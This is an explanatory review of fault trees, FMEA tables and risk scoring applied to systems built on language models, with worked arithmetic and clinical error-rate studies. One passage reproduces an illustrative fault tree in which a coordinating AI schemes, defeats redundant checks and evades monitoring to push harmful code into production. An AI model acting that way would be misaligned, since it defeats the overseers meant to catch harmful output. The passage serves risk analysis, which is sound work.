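# Quantified fault trees and failure-mode tables for systems built on language models, 2023 to 2026

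## How fault trees and failure-mode tables produce a risk figure

Fault tree analysis and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) are two established ways to work out how a system can fail. In a fault tree, an analyst starts from one unwanted event and works backwards to its causes. In an FMEA table, the analyst starts from the parts or steps of the system and works forwards to the effect of each failure. Both methods can produce a number that engineers use to decide whether a system is safe enough and what to fix first. Since 2023, researchers have tried both on language-model applications, which combine a text-generating model with other components such as document search, software tools, filters and human reviewers.

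Fault trees and failure-mode tables come from hardware engineering. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (Jahanian, 2025) dates the first fault trees to 1961, when they were used for a missile launch control system. According to *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), a calculation early in the Apollo project gave an unacceptably low probability of getting astronauts to the moon and back. Because of that result, NASA avoided quantitative risk analysis and relied on failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) until after the Challenger accident of 1986. The nuclear industry turned to probabilistic methods after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) wrote *Fault Tree Handbook* for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. *PFL* (Nicoletti, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues, 2023) lists that commission,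 the US Federal Aviation Administration and the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 among those that now require fault trees.

An analyst can often look up the failure rate of a valve or relay in years of records on near-identical parts. Nobody has such records for a language model released a few months ago, so a reader has to ask where every number in a risk study of a system built on one came from.

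### A fault tree with three causes

Take an assistant that answers questions from a company's documents. A retrieval step searches the documents for the right passage, a language model writes an answer from it, and a human reviewer reads the answer before it goes out. The analyst chooses one unwanted event to put at the head of the tree, the top event, and breaks it down:

- **Top event: a wrong answer reaches the user** (AND gate: both events below must happen)
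  - The draft answer is wrong (OR gate: either event below is enough)
    - Basic event R: retrieval fails to find the right passage
    - Basic event M: the model misstates the passage
  - Basic event V: the reviewer misses the error

Gates connect the events in a fault tree. A failure passes up through an AND gate only if every event beneath it has happened, and through an OR gate if at least one has. The analyst assigns a probability to each basic event, which is a cause she does not break down further.

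A cut set is any combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event, and it is minimal if every event in it is needed. R, M and V form a cut set that is not minimal, because the wrong answer would still get out without R or without M. The minimal cut sets are {R, V} and {M, V}. Jahanian describes a mechanical way to find them, which is useful when a tree has hundreds of events. The method starts with the top event and replaces each gate with its inputs. The inputs of an AND gate go side by side in one row, and each input of an OR gate gets its own row. Here the first replacement gives the row "draft wrong, V", and the second splits it into "R, V" and "M, V". Stamatelatos and colleagues work through a tree of the same shape in algebra, using a dot for AND and a plus for OR: D = A·(B + C) becomes D = (A·B) + (A·C).

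Minimal cut sets are useful even before anyone assigns probabilities, because they show whether any single failure can cause the top event. Such a failure would be a cut set with one member. This tree has none, because both of its cut sets pair a failure by the reviewer with one other failure. Without the reviewer, either of those other failures could cause the top event alone.

Some of the tree's omissions are deliberate. Each event either happens or does not, so the analyst must decide in advance whether a half-right answer counts as wrong. The tree covers one top event and only the causes she judged realistic. For example, it has no branch for an out-of-date document. She also counted every retrieval failure as a wrong draft, although a model that finds nothing may decline to answer. If that happens often, the tree needs another event, "the model answers anyway", joined to R by an AND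 gate.

### From the tree to a probability

Two events are independent if the occurrence of one does not change the probability of the other. For independent events the formulas are short:

AND: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

OR: P(A or B) = 1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B))

In the OR formula, the product on the right is the probability that neither event happens. Subtracting it from 1 gives the probability that at least one does.

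Now some numbers, all of them invented. Suppose that retrieval fails on 4% of questions, that the model misstates the passage on 3%, and that the reviewer misses 20% of wrong drafts. Then:

P(draft wrong) = 1 − 0.96 × 0.97 = 0.0688

P(wrong answer reaches the user) = 0.0688 × 0.20 = 0.01376

That is about 14 wrong answers per thousand questions. The reviewer's 20% miss rate is a share of the wrong drafts, not of all drafts, because an AND gate multiplies the probability of A by the probability of B given that A has happened. If the reviewer missed every error this system makes, the figure would rise to 0.0688, five times as high. The risk figure can therefore depend heavily on whether the events in a language-model application are independent.

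Most fault tree software uses the rare-event approximation, which multiplies the probabilities within each minimal cut set and adds the results. Here it gives 0.04 × 0.20 + 0.03 × 0.20 = 0.014, which is less than 2% too high. Jahanian shows that any error in the sum is an overestimate, so the approximation is at least cautious when the basic events are independent. Stamatelatos and colleagues consider it accurate for basic events with probabilities below 0.1, and warn users that programs often apply it by default. If retrieval failed on 40% of questions and the model misstated 30%, the approximation would give 0.14 instead of the exact 0.116, about a fifth too high. Hardware failures are usually rare enough for this not to matter, but a language model's failures may not be.

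A more accurate approximation combines the cut sets with the OR formula instead of adding them. On the original numbers it gives 0.01395, which is still slightly high because it treats the reviewer's lapse as a separate event in each cut set. Jahanian corrects this by removing any event that all the cut sets share and multiplying by its probability once at the end. For this small tree, that gives the exact figure of 0.01376.

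The tree can also show which repair would reduce the risk most. Perfect retrieval would lower the top-event probability to 0.006, and a model that never misstated a passage would lower it to 0.008. Stamatelatos and colleagues rate such comparisons as highly as the top-event probability itself, and they can be less sensitive to poor estimates. If the reviewer's 20% miss rate was a poor guess, the 0.01376 would be wrong, but perfecting retrieval would still reduce the risk more than perfecting the model, as long as the reviewer misses both kinds of error at the same rate.

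### Failure-mode tables and the risk priority number

An FMEA begins with a list of the steps in a process. For each step, a team writes down the ways it can go wrong (the failure modes) and the causes and effects of each. The American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM) teaches the method to radiotherapy clinics, and the worked example in its *TG100 Implementation Guide* is the import of scans into a treatment-planning system. Staff might import the wrong patient's images because of a slip in selecting the patient, the wrong imaging study because of poor training or miscommunication, or corrupt data because of a software error. Any of the three can lead staff to irradiate the wrong volume.

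The team then gives each failure mode three scores from 1 to 10:

- occurrence (O), for how likely the cause is
- severity (S), for how bad the effect is if nobody stops it
- detection (D), for how hard the failure is to catch in time, so that 10 is the worst

The product O × S × D is the risk priority number (RPN), which runs from 1 to 1,000. Teams sort the table by RPN, and often by severity too, so that they don't overlook rare catastrophic failures. In its guide, AAPM accepts that two groups may well produce different tables, since every department works differently. Comparing RPNs between clinics is therefore of little use.

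Failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA) is FMEA plus a ranking of the failures by criticality. Strictly, a table with RPNs is an FMECA, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) lists the RPN under FMECA. Medical physicists mostly call such a table an FMEA.

A failure-mode table can contain probabilities instead of scores. Stamatelatos and colleagues give an example for two amplifiers in parallel, each with a failure probability of 0.001. In 90% of failures, the amplifier goes open-circuit and the other keeps working. The remaining 10% are short circuits and miscellaneous faults, which they assume cause the whole system to fail. The probability of system failure from a single cause is then 2 × 0.001 × 0.10 = 0.0002. The table omits the case where both amplifiers go open-circuit together, because FMEA and FMECA consider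 one fault at a time and combinations need an AND gate.

### A scored table for medical AI

Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2024), in *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications*, applied the radiotherapy method to a clinical workflow with an AI system in it. The system was generic, something like software that finds tumours in PET/CT scans. It was not a language model. A physician, or a board of physicians, interprets its output and decides on treatment. These are five of the rows in their table:

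| Failure mode | Cause | O | S | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model prediction | Non-robust model | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |
| Faulty model prediction | Improper input | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |
| Faulty model prediction | Hardware failure | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Faulty data interpretation | Human error | 3 | 10 | 4 | 120 |
| Faulty data interpretation | Faulty AI output | 6 | 10 | 2 | 120 |

The 240, the highest figure in the table, rests on an assumption rather than on tests of a model. Mercolli and colleagues reason that a clinic that knows nothing about a model's robustness has to assume the model is unreliable. They set occurrence at 3 because they expect ordinary inputs and no deliberate attacks, severity at 8 because the software might overlook a tumour, and detection at 10 because the error might go unnoticed. Improper input scores lower because the resulting output should look wrong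 to a clinician. The scoring is a sensible way to decide where to put extra checks, but it is not evidence of how often medical AI fails, and they do not present it as such.

Two things in the scores do not quite fit. Mercolli and colleagues explain a detection score of 10 as a failure that staff detect in 20% of cases or fewer. The scale they adopted, from AAPM's Task Group 100, assigns a 10 when more than 20% of failures go undetected, so a check that caught three in four errors would also get a 10. They also give faulty AI output an occurrence score of 6 as a cause of misinterpretation. On the Task Group's scale, a 6 means between 0.2% and 0.5%, but the three causes of a faulty prediction have scores of 3, 2 and 1, which correspond to a combined rate of about 0.08%. Combining these causes through an OR gate would have exposed the mismatch, which can go unnoticed when the scores are in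 separate rows of a table.

Mercolli and colleagues also drew a fault tree, without probabilities. In its AI branch, an AND gate joins a faulty output to the physicians' failure to recognise it, so the physicians have the same role as the reviewer in the question-answering example. Mercolli and colleagues conclude that a clinic could concentrate its safeguards on the physicians' decision and then lower the detection score when it repeats the analysis.

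### Event trees, Bayesian networks and risk matrices

An event tree runs in the opposite direction to a fault tree. It starts from one initiating event, such as a wrong draft answer, and branches at each safeguard according to whether it works. For example, a filter may stop the draft or let it through, and a reviewer may catch the error or miss it. Each branch's probability is conditional on the branches before it. Analysts often use a fault tree to calculate the probability that a given safeguard fails.

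A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables pointing to it. The network can therefore represent a factor that makes an event more likely without making it certain, which plain AND and OR gates cannot express. For example, an ambiguous question might make both a model error and a reviewer's lapse more likely.

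A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other, and the analyst puts each risk in a cell. Touzet and colleagues cite the UK's National Risk Register, which compares pandemics with cyber attacks this way. They call the approach semi-quantitative because it attaches numbers to qualitative judgements.

### Probabilities, frequencies and scores

A probability lies between 0 and 1 and applies to a stated trial, such as one question or one patient. A frequency counts events over an amount of time or use, and can exceed 1. If the invented assistant answered 5,000 questions a day, a probability of 0.01376 per question would mean about 69 wrong answers a day. Jahanian gives the example of a relay with a failure rate of 0.00000006 per hour and a repair time of eight hours. The probability that the relay is out of order at a given moment is about the failure rate multiplied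 by the repair time, which is 0.00000048 with no unit, because the hours cancel.

Multiplying two probabilities at an AND gate makes sense, but multiplying two hourly rates gives a quantity per hour squared, which is not a failure rate. When a failure requires two parts to be down at once, Jahanian multiplies each part's failure rate by the probability that the other is already down, then adds the two products.

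Probabilities can be combined only if they count failures over the same unit of exposure, such as a sentence or an answer. If each sentence has a 3% chance of containing a misstatement, and the sentences go wrong independently, a five-sentence answer has about a 14% chance of containing at least one.

An ordinal score ranks failures but doesn't show how far apart they are. On the occurrence scale that Mercolli and colleagues use, 1 stands for less than 0.01% and 10 for more than 5%, so a score ten times as high means a failure more than 500 times as frequent. An RPN of 240 is therefore not eight times the risk of an RPN of 30, and Mercolli and colleagues wonder whether multiplying the three scores is meaningful. An RPN also can't be used in a fault tree, so an analyst who needs a probability for the non-robust model has to go back to the occurrence score of 3, look up the percentage it stands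 for, and ask who counted or guessed it.

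## Finding the studies and sorting them by how far they quantify

Most papers found by searching for "fault tree" or "FMEA" together with "large language model" use the language model to draft the tree or fill in the table for some other system, such as a radiotherapy service, a sensor or a nuclear plant. Reviews of this work already exist, including *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (Younus, Kabir and colleagues, 2025), which surveys ways to automate FMEA with machine learning and language models, partly because the tables take a lot of expert labour and depend heavily on who fills them in. Papers that use a language model this way often contain scores and percentages that are easy to mistake for the model's own failure rates.

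### When the language model does the analysis

The Radiation Planning Assistant, a web service from the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, automatically outlines organs and tumours on a patient's scan and plans the radiotherapy. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could identify failures that two earlier expert analyses of the service had missed. Each team member chose one of four models and prompted it in their own way. The models produced 190 failure modes in total. The team threw out 44 as meaningless or irrelevant and 67 as duplicates, which left 79 new ones.

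The experts then scored the 79 failure modes by consensus, without looking at the models' scores. Three had an RPN above 125, a threshold from an earlier study, and all three concerned confusion over staff roles. The highest, at 360, was a user skipping the quality checks because they believed the software or a colleague had already done them. The models' RPNs averaged 110 and the experts' averaged 36, mainly because the models rated failures as more severe and harder to detect. The team may have widened the gap a little by keeping the higher RPN when overlapping failure modes had different ones. Both averages describe failures in a radiotherapy service, so they don't measure how often a language model fails.

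Shetiya, Garikapati and Sohoni (2024), in *FTA generation using GenAI with an Autonomy sensor Usecase*, asked chatbots for a fault tree of a malfunctioning lidar, the laser sensor that many self-driving cars use to measure distance. Gemini first offered links to existing research, then a generic explanation that did not mention lidar. ChatGPT drew an unreadable picture. Perplexity did best, with a diagram that used OR gates. Although it concerns a self-driving car, the paper does not belong with perception fault trees, whose basic events are errors of a machine-learning perception system, or with the studies of language-model applications.

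The third example comes from nuclear risk modelling. Rychkov, Picoco and Caleca (2024), in *Impact of Generative AI (Large Language Models) on the PRA model construction*, asked Microsoft Copilot for the fault tree of a system that needs two of its three components to work. The system fails when any two components fail, so its minimal cut sets are {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C}. Copilot left out {B, C}. If each component failed independently with a probability of 0.01, the correct tree would give a system failure probability of 0.000298, while Copilot's tree would give 0.000199, which is a third too low. When the researchers gave the faulty tree back to Copilot for review, it found no error until they changed "two out of three" in the description to "any two out of three".

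Rychkov and colleagues, of the French electricity company EDF, later added a footnote saying that newer models got all their examples right at the first attempt, so the particular mistake is out of date. They mainly recommended checking generated trees automatically, and *Structured Reasoning for Fault Tree Generation through Schema-Guided Decomposition* (Kim, Souza and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do some of this. In their system, a language model extracts the functions and components from a plant description and links each component to failure modes from a fixed list, which Kim and colleagues based on existing fault trees. An engineer reviews the result, and conversion rules turn it into gates. Kim and colleagues then compare the tree's minimal cut sets with those of a reference tree, because trees that look different can have the same logic. Every cut set in Copilot's tree was correct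 (a precision of 1), but the tree had only two of the three it needed (a recall of 0.67).

### The test: is the language model inside the analysed system?

A study is relevant here if the language model is part of the system being analysed for failures. None of the four papers above qualifies, because the analysts used the language model only as a tool for analysing a radiotherapy service, a lidar and nuclear plant equipment.

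The analysed system must be built on a language model. The Radiation Planning Assistant and the tumour-finding software that Mercolli and colleagues scored both contain AI, but neither meets this requirement. A paper must also do more than report how often a language model gets something wrong. *JFTA-Bench* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can use a fault tree to help someone diagnose a malfunction over a long conversation. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found every fault in 53.76% of cases. But the benchmark's 126 fault trees describe breakdowns in fields such as power and aerospace, not the model's own errors.

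The same software can write fault trees or be part of the system being analysed. Suppose EDF let Copilot write trees for a real plant, with an engineer to check them. Copilot and the engineer would then form a language-model application, and an analyst could draw a tree for the top event "an incomplete fault tree enters the plant's risk model". The missing cut set would be an example of one of its basic events, although a handful of prompts would be too few to estimate that event's probability. Models of deliberate misuse, in which an attacker uses a chatbot to prepare a cyber attack, differ because the unwanted event is the attack, not a malfunction of the application.

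A reader can sort many papers quickly by title. The reference list of *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026) includes "LLM-driven FMEA for safe human-robot collaboration in disassembly" and a framework for "automating" FMEA with language models. Words like "driven", "automating" and "assisted" usually mean that the model performs the analysis. Other titles are ambiguous. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), "LLM-based" describes the systems, not the techniques. The paper is about how groups of agents fail, where an agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps with software tools. In such cases the reader has to find the sentence that defines the analysed system.

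Searching by method name also misses studies that count failures without calling the work FMEA or fault tree analysis. Searches for "hallucination rate", "omission" and "error taxonomy" are better for finding these. Citations can also reveal relevant studies. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026), for example, names neither method in its title but cites the US military's FMECA procedures. Catalogues such as *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025), which lists FMEA among many strategies for systems built on language models, are useful for choosing a method but do not analyse a system.

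Relevant studies are scarce even in medicine, where researchers have tested language models extensively. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summarisation, reports that only one of the 30 such studies in a scoping review by Bednarczyk et al. analysed risks to patient safety.

### Four levels of quantification

Studies that pass the test differ in how far they go towards a risk figure:

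1. A list of failure modes. The study names the ways in which the application can fail but attaches no numbers to them.
2. Ordinal scores. People score each failure mode, and may work out an RPN.
3. Measured rates without a tree. Someone counts failures over a stated number of sentences, documents or tasks, but does not combine the rates into the probability of a top event.
4. A computed top-event probability with its uncertainty. The study combines the probabilities of basic events through gates and gives a range for the result.

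A study's level depends on where its numbers came from. If a team chose an occurrence score in a meeting, the study is at level two. If the team chose it after counting failures in a test, the count is level three evidence, but the RPN calculated from the score is still ordinal.

The range at level four has to come from the basic events. In the invented question-answering assistant, the draft was wrong with a probability of 0.0688 and the reviewer missed 20% of wrong drafts. If the analyst knew only that the reviewer missed between 10% and 40% of wrong drafts, the top-event probability would lie between about 0.007 and 0.028. A study that gave only the middle figure of 0.014 would not show that the risk might be twice as high.

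The level shows how a reader can use a study's result, not how good the study is. A careful list may include a failure that nobody thought to count, while a precise rate may be for an error that harms no one. Each basic event in a fault tree needs a probability, which a level three study can supply directly if its unit of exposure fits. A level two study can only help to decide which events to include.

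### An inventory of studies

Besides the paper on multi-agent systems, level one includes *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which looked for systematic failure modes in an agent that analyses clinical data. The level two study is *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues, 2026), which adapted FMECA to clinical summaries. Three studies count errors in clinical text: *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025); *Evaluating Large Language Models for Drafting Emergency Department Discharge Summaries*; and *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (2026).

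| Study | Field | Method | Level | Source of the numbers | Sample | Model or set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* | Groups of agents | Analysis of failure modes | 1 | None | Standard agent configurations | Generic |
| Wu and colleagues | Clinical data analysis | Test of an agent over five stages | At least 1 | Trial on a published study's data and code | Data on 7,802 patients | Claude, in three interaction modes |
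| Bednarczyk and colleagues | Hospital discharge summaries | FMECA | 2 | Reviewers' scores on 5-point scales | 36 summaries, 4 patients | GPT-OSS 120B |
| Asgari and colleagues | Notes of primary care consultations | Sentence-by-sentence error labelling | 3 | Doctors' labels | 12,999 sentences, 450 notes | 18 experimental configurations |
| *Evaluating Large Language Models for Drafting Emergency Department Discharge Summaries* | Emergency discharge summaries | Review by error type | 3 | Reviewers' comparison with the original notes | 100 encounters | GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 |
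| *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* | Radiology summaries for patients | Substitution of terms in reports | 3 | Failures counted by category of term | 382 to 1,558 per category | GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

Sample size means something different in almost every row. The 12,999 sentences come from only 450 notes, and the 36 discharge summaries come from only four patients, so a large count can rest on a narrow range of cases. The 7,802 patients are the people in the dataset that the agent analysed, not separate trials of the agent.

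Model versions matter for a similar reason. The footnote about Copilot shows how quickly a newer model can eliminate a failure, and a rate measured on GPT-3.5-turbo is now historical evidence. A new prompt can change the rate even if the model stays the same, so a reader who wants to reuse a number needs to know the whole set-up in which it was measured.

### Is there a study at level four?

No study in the table reaches level four. A few searches of preprint servers and PubMed also found no study that computes a top-event probability, with its uncertainty, for a deployed language-model application.

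That is weak evidence that none exists, because reliability engineers often publish in venues that the searches did not cover systematically. The most likely venues are the conferences ESREL, PSAM and SAFECOMP, the journal *Reliability Engineering and System Safety*, and the journals and proceedings of the engineering society IEEE. The one paper from PSAM's 2026 meeting discussed here, by Kim and colleagues, uses the language model as the analyst. Anyone who wants to claim the first level four study should search those venues beforehand.

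Such studies are also likely to be few because the failure modes of a language model are hard to list in advance. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. According to the same paper, classical probabilistic risk assessment assumes that analysts can broadly identify and specify the failure modes beforehand. Doing so is harder for a program that accepts any text and can answer with any text.

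The nearest thing to a level four result is a worked example on a website about delegation risk, the risk of handing tasks to AI systems. The example is on a page called *Nuclear Safety*, which has no byline, but *About This Site* names Ozzie Gooen as the main author, with substantial help from the language model Claude. The top event is "harmful code in production", and an OR gate joins three ways to reach it:

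- Code review, automated code analysis and testing all fail (0.01 each) and a human approves the code (0.1), which gives 0.0000001.
- A coordinating AI schemes (0.001), defeats the redundant checks (0.01) and evades monitoring (0.01), which also gives 0.0000001.
- A human overrides the checks (0.01) with malicious intent (0.0001), which gives 0.000001.

The total is about 1.2 in a million per year, slightly above the one-in-a-million target at the top of the tree. Gooen describes the site's numbers as illustrative and not validated, and the example gives no range, so it demonstrates the method but is not a level four study.

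The tree is still useful practice for a reader because its arithmetic is right but its result is unusable. None of the nine inputs has a unit of exposure, yet the total is per year. If the inputs apply to each code change, a company that makes 10,000 changes a year would face a yearly probability of about 1.2%, not 1.2 in a million. The first branch also has no event for somebody submitting harmful code, and the tree doesn't estimate how often this happens, so the branch's 0.0000001 is only the probability that such code gets through once it exists.

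## Scoring failure modes and counting errors in clinical text

Few researchers have examined in detail the errors language models make in clinical text. *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models* (Bednarczyk, Reichenpfader and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 studies of clinical summarisation. Six sorted the models' errors into categories, and four of these also counted them. Ten of the 30 relied entirely on automated measures. Most of these measures compare a summary's wording with that of a reference text, so a summary that drops the word "not" can still score almost perfectly.

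Researchers who do examine the errors either score them, as in an FMECA, or count them.

### How the Geneva group scored discharge summaries

For their 2026 FMECA of discharge summaries, Bednarczyk and colleagues, from the same hospital group, worked in four steps:

1. A panel of eight experts from different disciplines drew up a list of failure modes from the literature and from brainstorming. The final list has 14, grouped into categories.
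2. They adapted the three usual FMECA scores (occurrence, severity and detectability) to 5-point ordinal scales.
3. GPT-OSS 120B, a model that hospitals can run on their own computers, wrote 36 discharge summaries from the real records of four patients.
4. Reviewers annotated the summaries independently, in two rounds.

Agreement between the reviewers improved from the first round to the second. By the end, it was moderate to substantial on which failure modes a summary contained, and good on the severity and detectability scores. The framework also scored 79.2 out of 100 on an adapted version of a standard usability questionnaire, which suggests that reviewers found it easy to use but is not evidence that their scores were right.

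Researchers often describe Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, as "moderate" from 0.41 to 0.60 and "substantial" from 0.61 to 0.80. The correction makes a large difference when a failure is rare. Suppose two reviewers each find a made-up diagnosis in 10% of summaries and agree on 90% of all summaries. If they had marked summaries at random at the same 10% rate, they would still have agreed on about 82%. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44, which is moderate, and each reviewer confirms only half of the failures the other found.

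Disagreement of this kind affects occurrence more than the other two scores. A reviewer can judge the severity of an error from a single summary, but occurrence depends on how many summaries reviewers decide contain the error. Bednarczyk and colleagues tested agreement on failure modes, severity and detectability, but not separately on occurrence. To turn one of their occurrence scores back into a percentage, a reader needs to know the cut-offs between the scale's five points and whether the percentage refers to summaries, sentences or patients.

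### Why four patients are too few to estimate occurrence

Thirty-six summaries of four patients average nine per patient. Summaries of the same patient draw on the same records, so they are likely to share errors. If reviewers found a missing allergy in nine of the 36, all nine could be about one patient whose allergy appeared only in an old letter. The reviewers would then have found one difficult record among four, even though 25% of the summaries had the error.

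Statisticians allow for this with an effective sample size, the number of unrelated summaries that would give the same amount of information:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of summaries, m is the number per patient, and ρ is the correlation between summaries of the same patient. The 36 summaries count as 36 independent summaries if ρ is 0, about seven if it is 0.5, and four if it is 1.

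The difference is largest for failures that nobody saw. If a failure mode never appeared in 36 unrelated summaries, the analyst could be 95% confident that it affects no more than 8% of summaries. With only four unrelated cases, the limit is 53%. A low occurrence score could therefore mean that the failure is rare, or that none of the four patients had the kind of record that causes it, such as a stopped prescription for a blood thinner.

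This does not undermine the study's main purpose, which was to develop a scoring method and test whether reviewers could apply it consistently. But its occurrence scores cannot be assumed to hold at another hospital, or even for other patients in Geneva.

*Development and Clinical Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Based System* describes a system that rewrites heart-scan reports for patients and includes a much shorter failure analysis. Before the study, the team listed three failure modes: made-up clinical implications, missed changes over time, and misread numbers. The reviewers found one hallucination, in which the system wrongly inferred that a patient had been treated with a pacemaker. This shows that a failure from the list can happen, but one event in a small sample can't establish a rate.

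### Counting unsupported and missing sentences

Asgari and colleagues counted errors in notes of primary care consultations. They produced notes from 25 transcripts in each of 18 experiments, for a total of 450. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript and labelled it a hallucination if nothing in the transcript supported it. They labelled any clinically relevant transcript sentence missing from the note as an omission. An error was major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

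| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Number found | 191 | 1,712 |
| Divided by | 12,999 note sentences | 49,590 transcript sentences |
| Rate | 1.47% | 3.45% |
| Major errors | 84 (44%) | 286 (16.7%) |
| Errors per note | 0.42 | 3.8 |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

The last two rows divide the published counts by the 450 notes. Asgari and colleagues correctly conclude from the two percentages that omissions are more common than hallucinations, but the percentages have different denominators. Omissions are nine times as common per note, compared with a little over twice as common going by the percentages.

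Asgari and colleagues also point out that an individual hallucination is more likely to be major than an individual omission. But omissions were so much more common that the notes contained more than three major omissions for every major hallucination. An analyst who included only hallucinations in a fault tree, because they seemed more dangerous, would leave out most of the major errors in this study.

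The 3.45% omission rate also understates how often the model drops something important, because the 49,590 transcript sentences include greetings and other talk that does not belong in a clinical note. If half of the sentences were clinically irrelevant, the omission rate among the relevant ones would be 6.9%.

The types of hallucination are useful for choosing basic events. Doctors classed 82 of the 191 hallucinations as fabrications, 56 as negations, 33 as mixing up unrelated topics and 20 as unsupported claims about causes. Asgari and colleagues consider the negations the most worrying, because they contradict what someone said in the consultation and mostly appeared in the note's plan for the patient. A reader without the transcript may be unable to tell which version is true.

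### What the 18 configurations have in common

The 1.47% hallucination rate is an average over very different set-ups, so it is not the rate of any system that a clinic could buy. All the generated notes came from one model, a 2023 version of GPT-4 (GPT-4-32k-0613), but the prompts and the number of steps varied. In Experiment 5, the model first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from the list. This extra step made the notes much worse. Experiment 5 produced 54 hallucinations, more than a quarter of the total, while Experiment 3, which used a structured prompt without the extra step, produced nine. If Experiment 5 produced as many sentences as the average experiment, its hallucination rate was about 7.5%, and the rate in the other experiments was about 1.1%.

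Other experiments in the series also had different setups. In Experiment 15, the model revised a poor note that already contained errors, and Experiment 18 used a separate public dataset. In Experiment 17, clinicians wrote the notes, which had fewer omissions but slightly more hallucinations than the model's.

The 450 notes also come from far fewer than 450 consultations. The main dataset, PriMock57, contains 57 mock consultations, and Asgari and colleagues reused the same transcripts whenever they compared prompts. An error caused by one confusing conversation can therefore reappear in multiple experiments, which is a milder version of the problem with the four Geneva patients.

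Reusing transcripts is a sensible way to compare prompts, and the comparisons are the most informative part of the study. Between Experiments 3 and 8, changes to the prompt reduced major omissions from 24 to 10 and major hallucinations from four to one. Between Experiments 6 and 11, major omissions fell from 61 to zero, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Asgari and colleagues also report a 25% reduction in hallucinations between Experiments 6 and 11, but that was a fall from four to three, which could be chance.

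Even if the notes were independent, finding no major omissions in 25 of them is consistent with as many as 11% of all notes having one, at 95% confidence. Experiment 11 was also one of the two best of the 18, and the best of many results tends to be partly due to luck. Testing on new consultations would show how much of the improvement remains.

Asgari and colleagues all worked for Tortus AI, whose product supplied the first prompts. They conclude that careful prompting can bring error rates below those of humans, comparing the major errors in their best experiments with an earlier study's average of one error and four omissions per human-written note. With minor omissions included, Experiment 8 had about 3.4 omissions per note and Experiment 11 about 2.2. Both are below four, but by a smaller margin, and the two studies had different reviewers, who may not have counted omissions the same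 way. Experiment 17 is the fairer test because the same researchers assessed both model-written and human-written notes, and there the model did no better than humans on omissions.

### The risk matrix for clinical notes

Asgari and colleagues then placed the major errors in a risk matrix based on methods for assessing medical devices. The matrix has five likelihood bands, from very low to very high, and five consequence classes, from minor to catastrophic. The consequence class depends on both the injury and the number of people affected, so the death of one patient is "major" and the death of several is "catastrophic".

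The likelihood bands in this matrix are very wide. An error's likelihood is rated very low if it occurs in fewer than 1% of cases, medium if it occurs in 10% to 60%, and very high only if it occurs in more than 90%. A failure in 6% of cases would be rated "low" here, but it gets the highest possible occurrence score, 10, on the scale that Mercolli and colleagues took from radiotherapy.

Each experiment had 25 notes, so an error in a single note gives a rate of 4%. An error can fall in the "very low" band only if nobody finds it in any note. Asgari and colleagues list this band as 0.5 errors per 25 examples and also as 1%, although 0.5 in 25 is 2%. The inconsistency makes little practical difference because 25 notes are too few to distinguish 1% from 2%.

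The likelihood band also depends on whether hallucinations are counted per sentence or per note. The per-sentence rate of 1.47% falls in the low band. If each of the 191 hallucinations had been in a different note, 42% of notes would have contained one, and the likelihood would be medium. Asgari and colleagues set the bands per 25 examples, so they do not apply to the per-sentence rate.

Unlike an FMECA, the matrix has no detection score. Likelihood is the chance that the error appears in the note, and consequence is what could happen if nobody corrects it. The resulting risk therefore assumes that no clinician checks the note. To estimate the risk with a check, an analyst also needs to know how often clinicians catch such errors.

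### A harm score that assumes the worst context

According to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, hallucination rates range from 1.47%, found by Asgari and colleagues, to 61.6%, depending on the task. For reports on removing blood clots from brain arteries, *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* gives rates of 23% to 25%. The models often got the side of the body wrong or named the wrong vessel.

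Moëll and Sand Aronsson (2025), in *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models*, scored eight kinds of harm from 0 to 10, separately for patients and clinicians, giving equal weight to frequency and severity. Where studies disagreed, they used the riskier context. For hallucinations, they had rates of 1% to 2% for tightly constrained note-taking and more than 60% for open-ended clinical questions. They used the higher figure, reasoning that real use is often open-ended, and scored hallucinations 8 for patients and 7 for clinicians.

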